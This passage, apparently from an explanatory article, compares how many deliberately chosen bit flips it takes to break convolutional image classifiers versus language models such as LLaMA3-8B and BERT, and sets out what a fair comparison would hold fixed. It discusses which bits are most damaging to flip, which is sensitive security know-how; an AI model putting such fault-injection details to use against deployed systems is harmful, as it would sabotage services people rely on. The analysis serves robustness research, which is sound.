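The number format could explain this apparent modest advantage for language models. The convolutional networks store these values as 32-bit integers, where flipping any of several high bits ruins the output. Language models often store them in floating point, where only one bit in 32 is the top exponent bit. If that were the only ruinous bit, 64 random flips would hit at least one such bit 87% of the time, close to the success rates Abumandour and colleagues report.

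### Thirteen flips and three flips

Most readers will find flip counts for the two kinds of network in separate papers. Rakin and colleagues needed 13 flips for ResNet-18, and Das and colleagues needed three for LLaMA3-8B, both in INT8. Those flips changed about one in 7 million of ResNet-18's 93 million weight bits and one in 21 billion of LLaMA3-8B's roughly 64 billion. The language model therefore looks about four times as fragile by number of flips, but about 3,000 times as fragile by share of bits flipped.

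The share of bits flipped is the wrong measure when the attacker chooses which bits to flip. Adding a billion unused 8-bit weights to ResNet-18 would reduce that share to one bit in about 620 million and make the network look 87 times as fragile, but the attack would still take 13 flips.

The plain count is also flawed, because "failure" meant accuracy no better than guessing for ResNet-18 but no valid answers at all for LLaMA3-8B. The written mathematics answers in Galil and colleagues' test are more comparable to ImageNet, because guessing scores close to zero on both.

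Relative losses can also be hard to interpret on tests with two answers. Galil and colleagues report that sign flips removed an average of 82% of BERT's accuracy at telling positive film reviews from negative ones. Its accuracy fell from 93% to an average of about 16%, far below the roughly 50% it would get by always giving the same answer. Perhaps the flips reversed its labels, or some of its outputs were invalid. Either way, an 82% loss on this test doesn't mean the same thing as an 82% loss in an image classifier.

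### What a fair test would hold fixed

Both networks should do the same task, so in practice convolutional networks should be compared with vision transformers, not chatbots. They should also use the same number format. *Impactful Bit-Flip Search on Full-precision Models* (2024) reports that one flip reduces a floating-point VGG-16 to negligible accuracy, while the 8-bit VGG-16 in *DeepHammer* took 13 flips.

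The attacker should have access to the same parts of each network, including any biases, normalisation weights and scale factors, and should be able to flip the same kinds of bit. The kind of bit can matter a lot, as ViT-B/16's results with sign and exponent bits show.

Search effort is harder to equalise, since a method developed on ResNets may work better on them. Even minor settings can affect the result. When Rakin and colleagues varied the number of images used to compute their gradients, the attack was strongest with 128 and weakest with 16, with no steady trend between. The best remedy is to run several different searches on every network and keep the lowest flip count for each. Finally, the failure threshold should be the same for every network, preferably at more than one level, because in Hector and colleagues' tests VGG-11 and ResNet-20 needed almost the same number of flips to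 fall to 75% accuracy but very different numbers to fall to 11%.

The table shows how the main comparisons measure up.

| Comparison | Task | Format | Layers and bits | Search effort | Failure measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Galil and colleagues, 48 classifiers | Same | Same | Same rule, unequal share of weights | Nearly the same | Same |
| Galil and colleagues, gradient searches | Same | Unclear | Unclear | Same methods | Same, but at different flip counts |
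| Abumandour and colleagues | Different | Different | Same rule | No search, 32 or 64 flips | Same |
| Syed and colleagues | Same | Same | Different | Random flips | Same |
| Xue and colleagues | Same | Same | Arithmetic, not weights | Random flips | Same |
| ResNet-18 against LLaMA3-8B | Different | Same | Different | Different | Different |

For deliberately chosen bit flips, the test of 48 classifiers comes closest to a direct comparison. Its main weakness is that it used a single simple method to pick the bits. Nobody has yet run SBFA, or any other search that tries many candidates across the whole model, on a vision transformer and a convolutional network of the same size, both in INT8.

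Such a test would also need several trained copies of each network, because the count varied so much between Hector and colleagues' copies of ResNet-20. Galil and colleagues mostly attacked one public copy of each network.
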